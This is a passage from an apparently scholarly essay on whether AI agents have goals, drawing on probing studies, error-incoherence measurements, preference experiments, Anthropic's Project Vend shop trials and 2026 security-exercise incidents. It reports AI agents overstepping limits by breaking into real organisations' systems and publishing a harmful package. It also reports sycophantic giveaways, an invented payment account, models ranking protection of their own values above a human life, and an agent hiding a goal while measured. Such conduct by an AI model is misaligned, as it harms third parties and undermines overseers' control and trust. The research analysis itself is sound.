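The long-term aim is *thought logging*, Chalmers's term for keeping a running record of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log would list the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move will probably win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Such a log would be especially useful when an agent goes wrong. If the agent turned right at the fork, the log would show whether it had another goal, had a false belief, planned badly or slipped in carrying out its plan.

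Existing methods are a long way from this, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Most probes can detect only propositions that a researcher has thought of in advance, so they would miss an unexpected goal. They also deal almost entirely with belief. Chalmers avoids some disputes about whether machines have minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat may have. That makes the project easier to start, but a log listing a goal in this sense would not show that the system wants anything the way a person does.

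Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, compared states inside language models with a particular human attitude, intention, in *Intention-like representations in language models?*. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's episode *#26 Iwan Williams*, he describes five marks of an intention:

- *Directive function.* A belief that there is beer in the fridge should fit the facts. An intention to put beer in the fridge should change them.
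- *Distality.* An intention can concern the distant future, such as retirement, as well as the next second.
- *Abstraction.* Someone can intend to get a well-paid job without having settled which job.
- *Commitment.* A person may want both to eat cake and to lose weight, but an intention settles the matter, and people don't usually reopen it without a reason.
- *Planning.* An intention to go on holiday leads to further intentions, such as buying tickets, and rules out others that conflict with it.

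Williams applied these marks to the features behind planned rhymes and to *function vectors*. Given the prompt "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will continue with "down" without being told to give opposites. Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few components of a model carry a compact representation of such a task, called a function vector. Inserting this vector while the model processed unrelated text made the model perform the task there.

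According to Friedman and Duede, Williams concluded that both kinds of state plausibly have a directive function, can be abstract, and can concern words at least ten places ahead. They fit the criteria of commitment and planning less well. A model that is going to end a line with "hat" may also keep "cat" active, and "cat" then influences the words it writes before the end of the line. We would not expect a person who had made up her mind to keep working towards the option she had rejected. Overall, Williams found that the states resemble intentions in many respects but differ in important ones.

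Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan and shape their main plan to suit it. A driver heading for one car park may choose a road that passes another in case the first is full, but she is still committed to the first. To find out whether "cat" is a backup plan or a sign of indecision, a researcher would have to make "hat" unavailable in various ways and see what the model did.

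### Whether the findings are too fragile

Friedman and Duede argue that methods that look for beliefs and goals inside a system are too fragile unless researchers also study its behaviour across many settings. An early probe for truth, for instance, was trained on affirmative sentences and failed on sentences containing "not", but this was discovered only when someone tested it on different sentences. Later probes did better.

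They also argue that a probe may detect the wrong one of several properties that usually occur together. A probe for truth might instead respond to what experts widely believe. If the exit in every training maze were in the brightest corner, a probe for the exit might read brightness, and the agent might be heading for the brightest corner rather than the exit. Only mazes with a dark exit would reveal the mistake. Even a state that tracks truth and guides action need not be a belief. A lawyer may treat her client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it, and this becomes clear when she stops after the trial. Researchers can detect such differences only by varying the circumstances and the stakes.

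*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that the two versions had almost nothing in common. An internal state can therefore cause the right behaviour in one format without being the model's general representation of the task.

Friedman and Duede would first study how a model's behavior changes with its instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history, then use what they learn to guide the study of its internals. Their example comes from research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish using signals that covered the whole body. Observations of hunting fish showed that prey produce signals covering a much smaller area. When the scientists tested signals like these,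 they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

A representationalist can accept most of this. Many representationalists already hold that a belief must work in the same way across different subjects and must guide what the system does, so a state that appears in only one format fails their criterion. Finding that a probe is fragile therefore counts against that probe, or against the state it reads, but not against the criterion. Better methods may find more stable states. Opiełka and colleagues went on to identify other vectors in the same models that represent concepts more stably across formats.

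The representationalist can also point out that more behaviour won't replace evidence from inside the system, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds however many settings an observer tries. By varying the settings, an observer can learn which internal states are worth looking for and whether they have the same function in each one. Interventions can then show whether one of those states produces the behaviour.

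How well this reply works depends on the system. Bush and colleagues saw their Sokoban network form plans on boards unlike any it had seen in training, some with extra boxes and some with walls that appeared or vanished. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of machinery in four other networks that they trained separately. The grid-world study examined one language model on one kind of task, and changing a single layer never changed the model's move. For that agent, the objection stands until someone finds a state that steers it and shows that the same state steers it in other situations.

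## Repeated runs: inconsistent errors, and what it is that has the goal

Researchers who have not found a goal inside a language model can still learn about its errors by giving it the same task many times. An agent that wants to reach the wrong corner of a maze should end up there on most runs, whereas one that wants the exit and sometimes slips should go wrong in different places on different runs. Repetition can also reveal that a model behaves differently from run to run, or whenever someone rewords the instruction. In that case, the goal may belong to something that exists only during one conversation, rather than to the model.

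### Error-incoherence

Many warnings about AI assume that a very capable system will pursue a single goal consistently, even if it is the wrong one. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this in a blog post, arguing that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they are "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior". *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, measured how well that description fits language models.

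They borrowed a method from statistics that splits error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency between runs, not from a consistent wrong result:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

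Suppose a question has four options and the first is right. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and those of the right answer. This sum is 0 for the right answer and 2 for any wrong one.

A model that is right on 70 per cent of runs, and picks each wrong option on 10 per cent, has an average answer of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Its average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Its squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12, which leaves a variance of 0.48. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. The same sums give these values for other models:

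| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Never right, spread evenly over the wrong answers | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| At random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 70% of the time, otherwise the same wrong answer | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| Right 70% of the time, the rest spread evenly | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
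| Right 99% of the time, the rest spread evenly | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 0.99 |

Error-incoherence is higher for the model that is right 70 per cent of the time than for the one that guesses, and highest for the almost perfect model. With only two options, error-incoherence on a single question equals the success rate, so the agent that turns left towards the exit eight times in ten scores 0.8. We would expect a high value from a system that has the intended goal and carries it out unreliably, so a high value by itself does not count against the claim that the system has that goal.

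For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error. Suppose that an agent takes the correct turn 90 per cent of the time at each of nine forks and always takes the wrong turn at a tenth fork. The ratio is 0.9 for each of the first nine forks but about 0.43 for all ten together, because the tenth accounts for more than half of the total error. An observer can infer from a low ratio that some errors recur, but not whether the agent wants to go the wrong way at the tenth fork or can't read that part of the map.

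These worked values apply to a model that picks one option on each run. For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models to state a probability for every option, and used a logarithmic version of the formula. With this method, a model that gave the right answer a probability of 70 per cent on every run would have no variance and would score 0. They report that the different versions gave similar results. For coding tasks they used squared error and scored each automatic test as a pass or a fail, so each test works like a fork.

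### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, questions about the model's own attitudes to safety (such as whether it would resist being switched off), and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes reported faults in real software. They collected at least 30 answers to almost every question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and collected three answers with each set.

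Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on every task and for every leading model. This is partly because models reason for longer on harder questions. To allow for this, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The researchers found the same pattern in the software tasks when they split runs by the number of actions.

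That comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal. Some questions may have only one answer that can be made plausible in a short argument, but several that can be supported at length. Longer reasoning would then be associated with more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model.

Larger versions of Qwen3 were more accurate than smaller ones on all the groups of general-knowledge questions. Their errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller versions or more so, though Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy.

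Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They infer that a network learns the correct objective sooner than it learns to stay on course over a long series of steps. If that is true of language models too, they should often have the right goal but pursue it poorly. But the networks only copied steps from examples, and the researchers decided what counted as their objective, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that have to work out what to do.

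Averaging several answers to the same question cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. An agent can't use this remedy once it has deleted a file or sent a message.

### What the critics said

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, while a model that is hardly ever wrong, with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, would count as very incoherent. The post also argues that the results for model size mostly go against the paper's conclusion, because in most of the experiments larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' or equally consistent. With Google's Gemma 3, errors became more consistent as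 size increased on four of five groups of questions.

Replying in the comments, the researchers accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and distinguished it from making few errors and from making the same kind of error throughout a single run. They changed their term to "error-incoherence" and revised their blog post, which now describes the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They stood by the result for longer tasks, which Hägele and colleagues call their most robust finding. They also defended measuring the make-up of the errors separately from their number, because developers are working hard to reduce the number and the researchers wanted to know what the remaining failures would look like.

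The critic's objection about bias matters most for goal ascription. Hägele and colleagues compare consistent errors to the pursuit of a wrong goal, but a small network that always misses the lowest point may be unable to find it. In the post, the critic distinguishes bias due to a lack of ability from bias due to a lack of propensity. An observer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a separate test of the ability.

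The two sides also disagreed about a system that hides its goal. The researchers replied that such a system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended, so its errors would show up as bias. That is true only if the tests include situations in which it acts on the hidden goal. If it behaved well whenever anyone was measuring, the results would contain only its ordinary mistakes, and its error-incoherence would be high. A commenter added that choosing at random is the best strategy in some games. If a researcher counted only one move as right, a perfect player would seem to make inconsistent errors.

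### Newer agents that repeat their mistakes

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found that many errors of newer agents are consistent. Mehta gave four models 200 questions that required facts from more than one document. Each agent tried every question ten times and could search for documents, read them or answer. On average, the agents took between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs.

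Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate, at 81.5 per cent. Yet 61 per cent of its errors came on questions where it followed at most two different sequences in ten runs, compared with 25 per cent for the older Llama 3.1 70B. Mehta checked hard questions on which the agents had been consistently marked wrong and found that about 30 per cent of the answers were right but worded differently from the official one, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

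The effect of voting is further evidence that the errors were not random slips. If Claude had had an 81.5 per cent chance of being right on every question, taking the majority answer of three runs would have raised its accuracy to about 91 per cent, but it rose only to 82.2 per cent. The errors must have been concentrated on particular questions, where another attempt usually failed too. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a wrong course.

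These results don't contradict the finding about long tasks, because Mehta's agents took only about five steps per question. But they do show that an observer can't assume a capable agent's mistakes will vary. An agent that repeatedly looks up the wrong document probably has a false belief or a bad search method, rather than a desire for the wrong answer.

Other variation between runs is harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents usually chose the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The inputs they gave those tools varied more, averaging 0.69. Agents succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time where their choice and order of tools was consistent and 61.2 per cent where it was not, but variation in the inputs had no significant connection with success. An agent that finds the same fact with different search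 terms each time is using different means to the same end, which Bennett took to be a sign of having a goal.

### Changes of wording and changes of task

The runs described so far mostly repeated one instruction. Goldstein and Levinstein worry about the instability that appears when the instruction changes slightly. They argue that if a small change in a question can make a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as using many means to promote a single goal.

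Some of the reported instability came from the way researchers marked the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that rigid marking methods often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. Better marking does not remove the whole problem. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased versions of a well-known set of general-knowledge questions, although their ranking hardly changed. One possible reason is that the original wording appeared in the models' training data.

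A drop in accuracy suggests fragile knowledge. Changes in what a model favours bear more directly on its goals, and here the evidence is mixed:

- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes choices such as whether to attend first to a watercolour left in the rain or to a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. Paraphrasing 262 such questions produced no reliable change in how often four models put the living creature first.
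- *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) returns to an earlier study of the trolley dilemma, in which someone can pull a lever to sacrifice one person and save several. The earlier prompt asked "Should I pull the lever?" and named the dilemma without describing it. With a prompt that avoided these features, four OpenAI models that had seemed to differ all gave utilitarian answers.
- *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that the choice of prompt can switch a particular preference on or off, including a preference for whichever option comes first. A prompt that has this effect with names is likely to have it with cities as well.

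Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, separated changes in wording from changes in task. They asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on six questions, such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. They either asked the question on its own or had the model choose while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They used 15 countries and repeated every choice 20 times with the two countries in each order.

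For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37 per cent). Paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent, and changing the randomness of the model's output did so in 5 per cent. A test with the usual threshold finds a difference in about 5 per cent of comparisons even when there is none, so the effects of paraphrasing and randomness were small at most. The models' views of countries were fairly steady when the prompt was reworded, but less steady when the task changed.

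The changes also had a consistent direction, which we would not expect from random slips. All five models moved towards Global South countries when writing a video script and towards Global North countries when answering the bare question.

### A separate agent in every session

Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the problem of instability. One is to accept that a language model has no stable goals and say that each session with it produces a different agent. On this view, someone who asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday has dealt with two agents, the second of which wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry.

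If this reply is right, goals will differ between sessions but last from the instruction to the end of the run. The investment-fund experiments give it some support, since agents with opposite instructions pursued opposite aims and most newer models kept to an explicit goal for all 30 quarters. The reply also fits the way many agents work, because each session starts without any memory of earlier ones. An agent that changed its aim halfway through a run without a new instruction would count against the reply, because even an agent that exists for only one run would then lack a stable goal.

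Treating each run as a separate agent has the awkward result that 30 runs of the same question become 30 agents. We could still study their errors together if we assume that agents produced by the same model and the same instruction have the same goal. That assumption is reasonable, but much of the explanation then comes from the model and the instruction.

The reply also makes it tempting to give each session whatever goal fits what happened in it, even if that means counting a dead end as the goal. That treats each run as a separate flawless agent of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. To avoid this, an observer has to settle on the goal from the instruction or the first few steps, before seeing the rest, and use it to predict what happens.

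### One goal beneath the changes

The other reply is that the model isn't really unstable. Its behaviour in every session might come from a single goal, such as pleasing the user. A person who wants to please will agree with a conservative uncle at lunch and a radical niece at dinner. On this view, as Goldstein and Levinstein put it, a model that contradicts itself between sessions may be saying things it doesn't believe, which would be evidence of lying rather than a lack of beliefs.

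This hypothesis would explain why an agent adopts the task a user sets, which the separate-agents view leaves unexplained. An employee also gets her tasks from someone else, but she usually has further desires, such as to be paid, that explain why she does them. A desire to please would similarly explain why a language model does the tasks it is given.

If the hypothesis is right, a model's answers should change when its audience seems to want something different, and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. The shifts between writing tasks fit the first prediction, since Reddit readers and teachers marking essays expect different things. But Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether the models' preferences had changed or only their guesses about what the user expected. The preference for the first option listed fits the second prediction less well, since a user who lists Peru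 before Japan gives no sign of wanting the answer "Peru".

Inconsistent mistakes are even harder to explain this way. When a model gives three different answers to the same science question over 30 runs, the wrong ones don't please anyone. The hypothesis needs a separate account of the model's limited ability, just as an ordinary goal ascription does.

The claim that the model lies to please the user also risks explaining too much. Almost any answer might please somebody, so an observer who infers what the user wanted from the model's answer will never find an exception. Researchers could avoid this by explicitly telling the model what the user hopes to hear, varying only that, and checking whether its answers change to match. To test whether the model is lying, they would need evidence from inside it that its belief stays the same while its answers change.

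The goal of pleasing the user may also be too simple an account of what agents do. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that training gives models shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Some of an agent's tendencies come from the text it first learned from, others from later training, and others from the developer's and the user's instructions. The agent may therefore have competing tendencies with no single underlying goal.

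### Characters

On a third view, goals belong to a character that the model plays. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued for this view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). A language model has learned from the words of a great many real and fictional people, and it continues a text in the voice that the text suggests. A chatbot usually speaks as a helpful assistant. When the assistant says it wants to help, the wish is part of the role, much as Macbeth's ambition belongs to the character and not the actor.

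"Role Play with Large Language Models" gives the example of a game of twenty questions in which the model claims to have thought of an object. If someone reruns its final reply from the same point in the game, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers just as well. It never had a particular object in mind. Goals may sometimes work the same way. If an agent could go on from the same point either as a character who wants the exit or as one who is curious about the dead end, there may be no fact yet about which of those it wants.

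A character differs from a session because the same character can appear in many sessions, and one session can contain several characters. The view therefore predicts that if a prompt brings back the same character, its goals should come back too, even if everything else is new. Trhlik and colleagues cite several studies in which telling a model to play a certain person reliably changed its values. In their own experiments nobody assigned a role, but the models made different choices when writing a video script, which meant speaking as its presenter. The script also called for a different tone and audience, so the change of speaker may not have been the cause.

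The comparison with an actor fails in one respect, because a language model may have no aims apart from its roles. The actor who plays Macbeth has aims of his own, such as earning a living, and stops plotting when the play ends. Role play can also cause real harm, since an agent that plays a thief can empty a bank account if it has access to one.

| What has the goal | What should stay the same | What would count against it |
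|---|---|---|
| The model | The goal, whatever the prompt | Changes that the goal can't explain, such as favouring the first option |
| The session | The goal, from instruction to finish | A change of aim during the run with no new instruction |
| The character | The goal, wherever the same character appears | Opposite aims from the same character in similar situations |

An interpretationist need not pick one of these for every purpose. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models sometimes invent a new name and use it to refer to a new thing. A library or a printing press can only pass on the meanings of other people's words. Beliefs, desires and intentions would explain how a model can do more, and an interpretationist requires only that they explain this.

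Their argument requires only enough stability for the hypothesis to explain the behaviour at hand. A model that coins a name and uses it consistently for one conversation may have an intention in that conversation, even if it would behave differently in another. The interpretationist can then ascribe the goal to whichever candidate lets an observer predict the most. For an agent fixing a program, that will usually be the session, since an observer can predict far more of the agent's actions from the instruction than from any general fact about the model.

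### Whether models have coherent preferences

If a model ranked outcomes the same way whatever it was asked to do, the case that its goals were its own would be stronger. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Utility Engineering* that large models do have such a ranking. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in many different pairs, and swapped the order of the options to cancel any preference for the first.

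To turn these choices into a ranking, they assumed that a model's utility for each outcome varies from one choice to the next around a fixed average:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average utility one unit above y, and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. Like the Boltzmann formula, the equation treats inconsistent choices as noise around a stable preference. The better the equation fits the model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

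A utility function fitted the preferences of large models better than those of small ones. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. The researchers concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", and reported that some models valued AI systems above people.

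Trhlik and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with 50 outcomes, again using the bare question and the four writing tasks. The overall order was very similar across these five settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. Every model tended to rank saving a life above receiving money, and money above debt. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the settings. The order was least stable for outcomes involving animals, human lives and the model's own survival. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other three settings.

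The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed even more. For a typical pair, the highest rate across the five settings was about two and a half times the lowest. Some of the more extreme ratios should be read with caution, because dividing by a utility close to zero turns a small shift into a huge number. The monetary value of a human life, a more intuitive case, nearly doubled from one setting to another.

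These results support only part of Mazeika and colleagues' claim. The broad ranking seems to belong to the model, since it persists when the task changes. The finer preferences, including those that seemed most alarming, depend on the task. Even this may overstate how much a model's preferences change, because the best point for a school essay may not be the one its writer cares about most.

Critics have also asked whether stated preferences affect what models do. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models which outcome they would like. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead looks at which real tasks models choose, and cites work by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in the preferences models revealed through their choices.

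*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a more demanding test. The researchers first confirmed that several models ranked outcomes consistently. They then gave the models realistic tasks and offered one of the outcomes in return for good work. No model did better work on any task when offered an outcome it had ranked highly than when offered one it had ranked low or offered nothing.

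On Stalnaker's account, a desire requires a disposition to act, so a preference that shows up only when someone asks for it, and never affects how hard the model works, is not a desire. We can't explain the lack of effect by assuming that the models were already doing their best, since Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to try harder. More likely, the models didn't believe the offers, because a line in a prompt promising to save a thousand lives is hardly credible. Researchers could test this by putting the models in a simulated world where good work visibly brings about the outcome, and comparing how well they work for outcomes they rank high and low.

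## Agents at work: what goal talk predicts and where it fails

An agent on a long job takes hundreds of actions, many of them after something has gone wrong. It therefore gives an observer far more to predict than a model that only has to say which of two outcomes it prefers. If the agent has a goal, someone who knows the goal should be able to make four kinds of forecast:

- The first half of a run should make much of the second half predictable. An agent that has spent an hour tracing a fault in a program should go on to repair it.
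- The agent should find new means when something blocks the old ones. If it can't install one testing tool, it should look for another.
- It should take steps that are useful only for what comes later, such as saving a copy of the program before changing it.
- It should pursue the same aim in a new setting, with whatever means that setting offers.

A list of an agent's habits is the natural alternative to a goal for predicting what it will do. If we know that an agent runs the tests after every change, we can predict much of the second half of a run, as long as nothing unusual happens. Habits are a poor guide once the usual method stops working or the setting changes, so those cases are the best ones for comparing the two approaches.

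### A shop that lost money

In the first trial of *Project Vend*, which lasted about a month in 2025, an AI agent managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The agent, called Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices, wrote to suppliers and messaged customers, nearly all of them Anthropic staff. Its instructions were to "generate profits", but the shop lost money.

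One explanation is that Claudius wanted a profit but reasoned badly about how to make one. Another is that it tended to please whoever was asking, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest language models may do in general. An observer could blame any loss on bad reasoning afterward, so the table counts only what an observer would have predicted from each explanation beforehand.

| What Claudius did | Expected if it wanted profit but reasoned badly | Expected if it tended to please |
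|---|---|---|
| Found suppliers of Dutch products when a customer asked for a Dutch chocolate milk | Yes | Yes |
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without research and sold them below cost | Yes | Yes |
| Gave discounts to customers who argued for them, and some goods away free | Only if it reasoned very badly | Yes |
| Announced an end to discount codes after criticism, then offered them again within days | Only if it forgot the reason | Yes |
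| Refused orders for sensitive items | No clear forecast | No |
| Passed up an offer of $100 for six soft drinks that cost $15 online | No | No |
| Kept charging $3 for a drink that was free in the next fridge, after a customer objected | No | No |
| Asked customers to pay into an account that it had made up | No | No |

Claudius's behaviour fits the goal of pleasing customers better than the goal of making a profit, mainly because of the direction of its mistakes. A shopkeeper who wants a profit but is bad at sums should sometimes charge too much or refuse a reasonable request. Claudius's pricing mistakes mostly favoured the customer. Consistent errors of this kind (low error-incoherence) suggest a competing aim or a systematic fault.

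The fault could still lie in its reasoning. An agent that believes whatever people tell it will end up with low prices, because customers rarely argue for high ones. Such an agent should improve once it has the facts. An employee gave Claudius one such fact, that 99 per cent of its customers qualified for the staff discount. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days. However, it relied on its own notes to remember earlier conversations, so it may have forgotten the decision.

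Neither account explains why Claudius, when a customer offered $100 for drinks, promised only to keep the request in mind. An agent trying to make a profit or please the customer would have accepted.

### What changed in the second phase

The second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers later months, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock and use a web browser to compare suppliers. Anthropic also instructed it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices went up, and weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared.

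This favours the view that Claudius wanted a profit. A profit-seeker that had been reasoning badly would have had reason to charge more once it learned what the goods cost, but an agent that wanted only to please would not. However, the comparison is confounded because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, and the staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

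Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. However, the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price, whereas a discount costs only part of it. If both agents tended to please, an observer should have predicted that they would find other ways to be generous as discounts and free items became rarer. Some of the extra refunds may only reflect extra sales.

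The two explanations can be combined. Perhaps Claudius wanted a profit but gave too much weight to the person it was dealing with. It should then do well with ordinary customers and badly with anyone who pushes, which is roughly what happened in the second phase. Claudius became much better at honest business. Yet when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and its manager were ready to sign, and cancelled only after someone told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Another employee talked Claudius into announcing that a colleague called Mihir was the new chief executive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an agent of the same kind in their newsroom into giving away its whole stock.

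Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If that is right, we would expect the same model to be too generous in other jobs where people can ask it for favours, and less so where nobody asks.

Evidence from newer models fits only partly and can't settle what was true of Claudius. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which models run a simulated vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 and Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the office experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Real shops remain harder to run than simulated ones, and Andon Labs' San Francisco store was losing money in September 2026. Its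 AI manager, Luna, had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the staff policy it had written. Dismissing an employee is unlikely to please them, and no goal that anyone would ascribe to a shop manager predicts that it will forget its own rules.

### Agents that should have stopped

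Customers could talk Claudius out of its assigned aim, but in four incidents in 2026, other Claude models kept to theirs when they should have stopped. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents that September. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. Claude Mythos 5 also published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

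The assigned goal broadly explains what happened. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing anything except the exercise. Mythos 5 decided early on to publish its package, then spent most of the run trying to get an account to publish it with. When one way of registering failed, it tried another. An observer who knew the task and had watched the first hour or so could have predicted much of this. The models also didn't try to hide what they had done, although an agent with a secret aim might have.

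But the goal doesn't explain why the models attacked strangers' systems. Someone who enters a lock-picking contest wants to open locks but still leaves the neighbours' doors alone. Either the models thought these systems were part of the exercise, or they didn't care enough whether they were.

Anthropic's researchers tested these explanations by returning to a point in a run, changing the text in the model's context, and letting it continue from there many times. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting that belief should have stopped it.

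| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Went ahead significantly less often |
| An internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that its surroundings were real | Stopped in every replay, compared with 5.5% without the statement |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added evidence that its surroundings were real | Admitted more often that they might be, but went ahead about as often |
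| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was real | Never went ahead by the same route |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Reminded it which systems belonged to the exercise | Stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |

A false belief explains much of what Opus 4.7 did. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one. Opus 4.7 almost never questioned this assumption, which was careless. Still, it behaved as an observer would expect of an agent that wanted to complete the exercise and thought it had permission.

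The internal research model's false belief itself needs explaining. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and decided that it was a replica. The researchers then showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to a fresh copy of the model, which judged that 66 per cent of it pointed to the real internet, compared with only 31 per cent in the original run. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

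This is awkward for Dennett's strategy, in which the observer infers a system's beliefs from the evidence the system has. An observer who did that here would have expected the model to conclude that the internet was real, and to stop. A better forecast would have allowed for the goal's effect on the model's belief. The goal's influence was limited, though. When the researchers added an instruction that let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

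A false belief explains less of what Mythos 5 did. Just before it committed to publishing the package, extra evidence raised the share of replays in which it said its surroundings might be real from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way. If it had been relying on the belief that everything was simulated, growing doubt should have made it stop or at least check, and it never checked systematically. It did stop when it was told outright, in a line of text, that the system was real, although in 22 per cent of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic uses the word "recklessness" for this pattern of holding back when the harm is certain but not taking more care when it is only possible.

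None of these explanations accounts for the reminder's effect. Its content was the same wherever it appeared, and three turns is a very short time for a goal, a belief or an attitude to risk to fade. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it was already doing so, much as the investment agents' goal drift seemed to come from copying their own past behaviour. An observer would predict this better from the design stance, based on how such models work.

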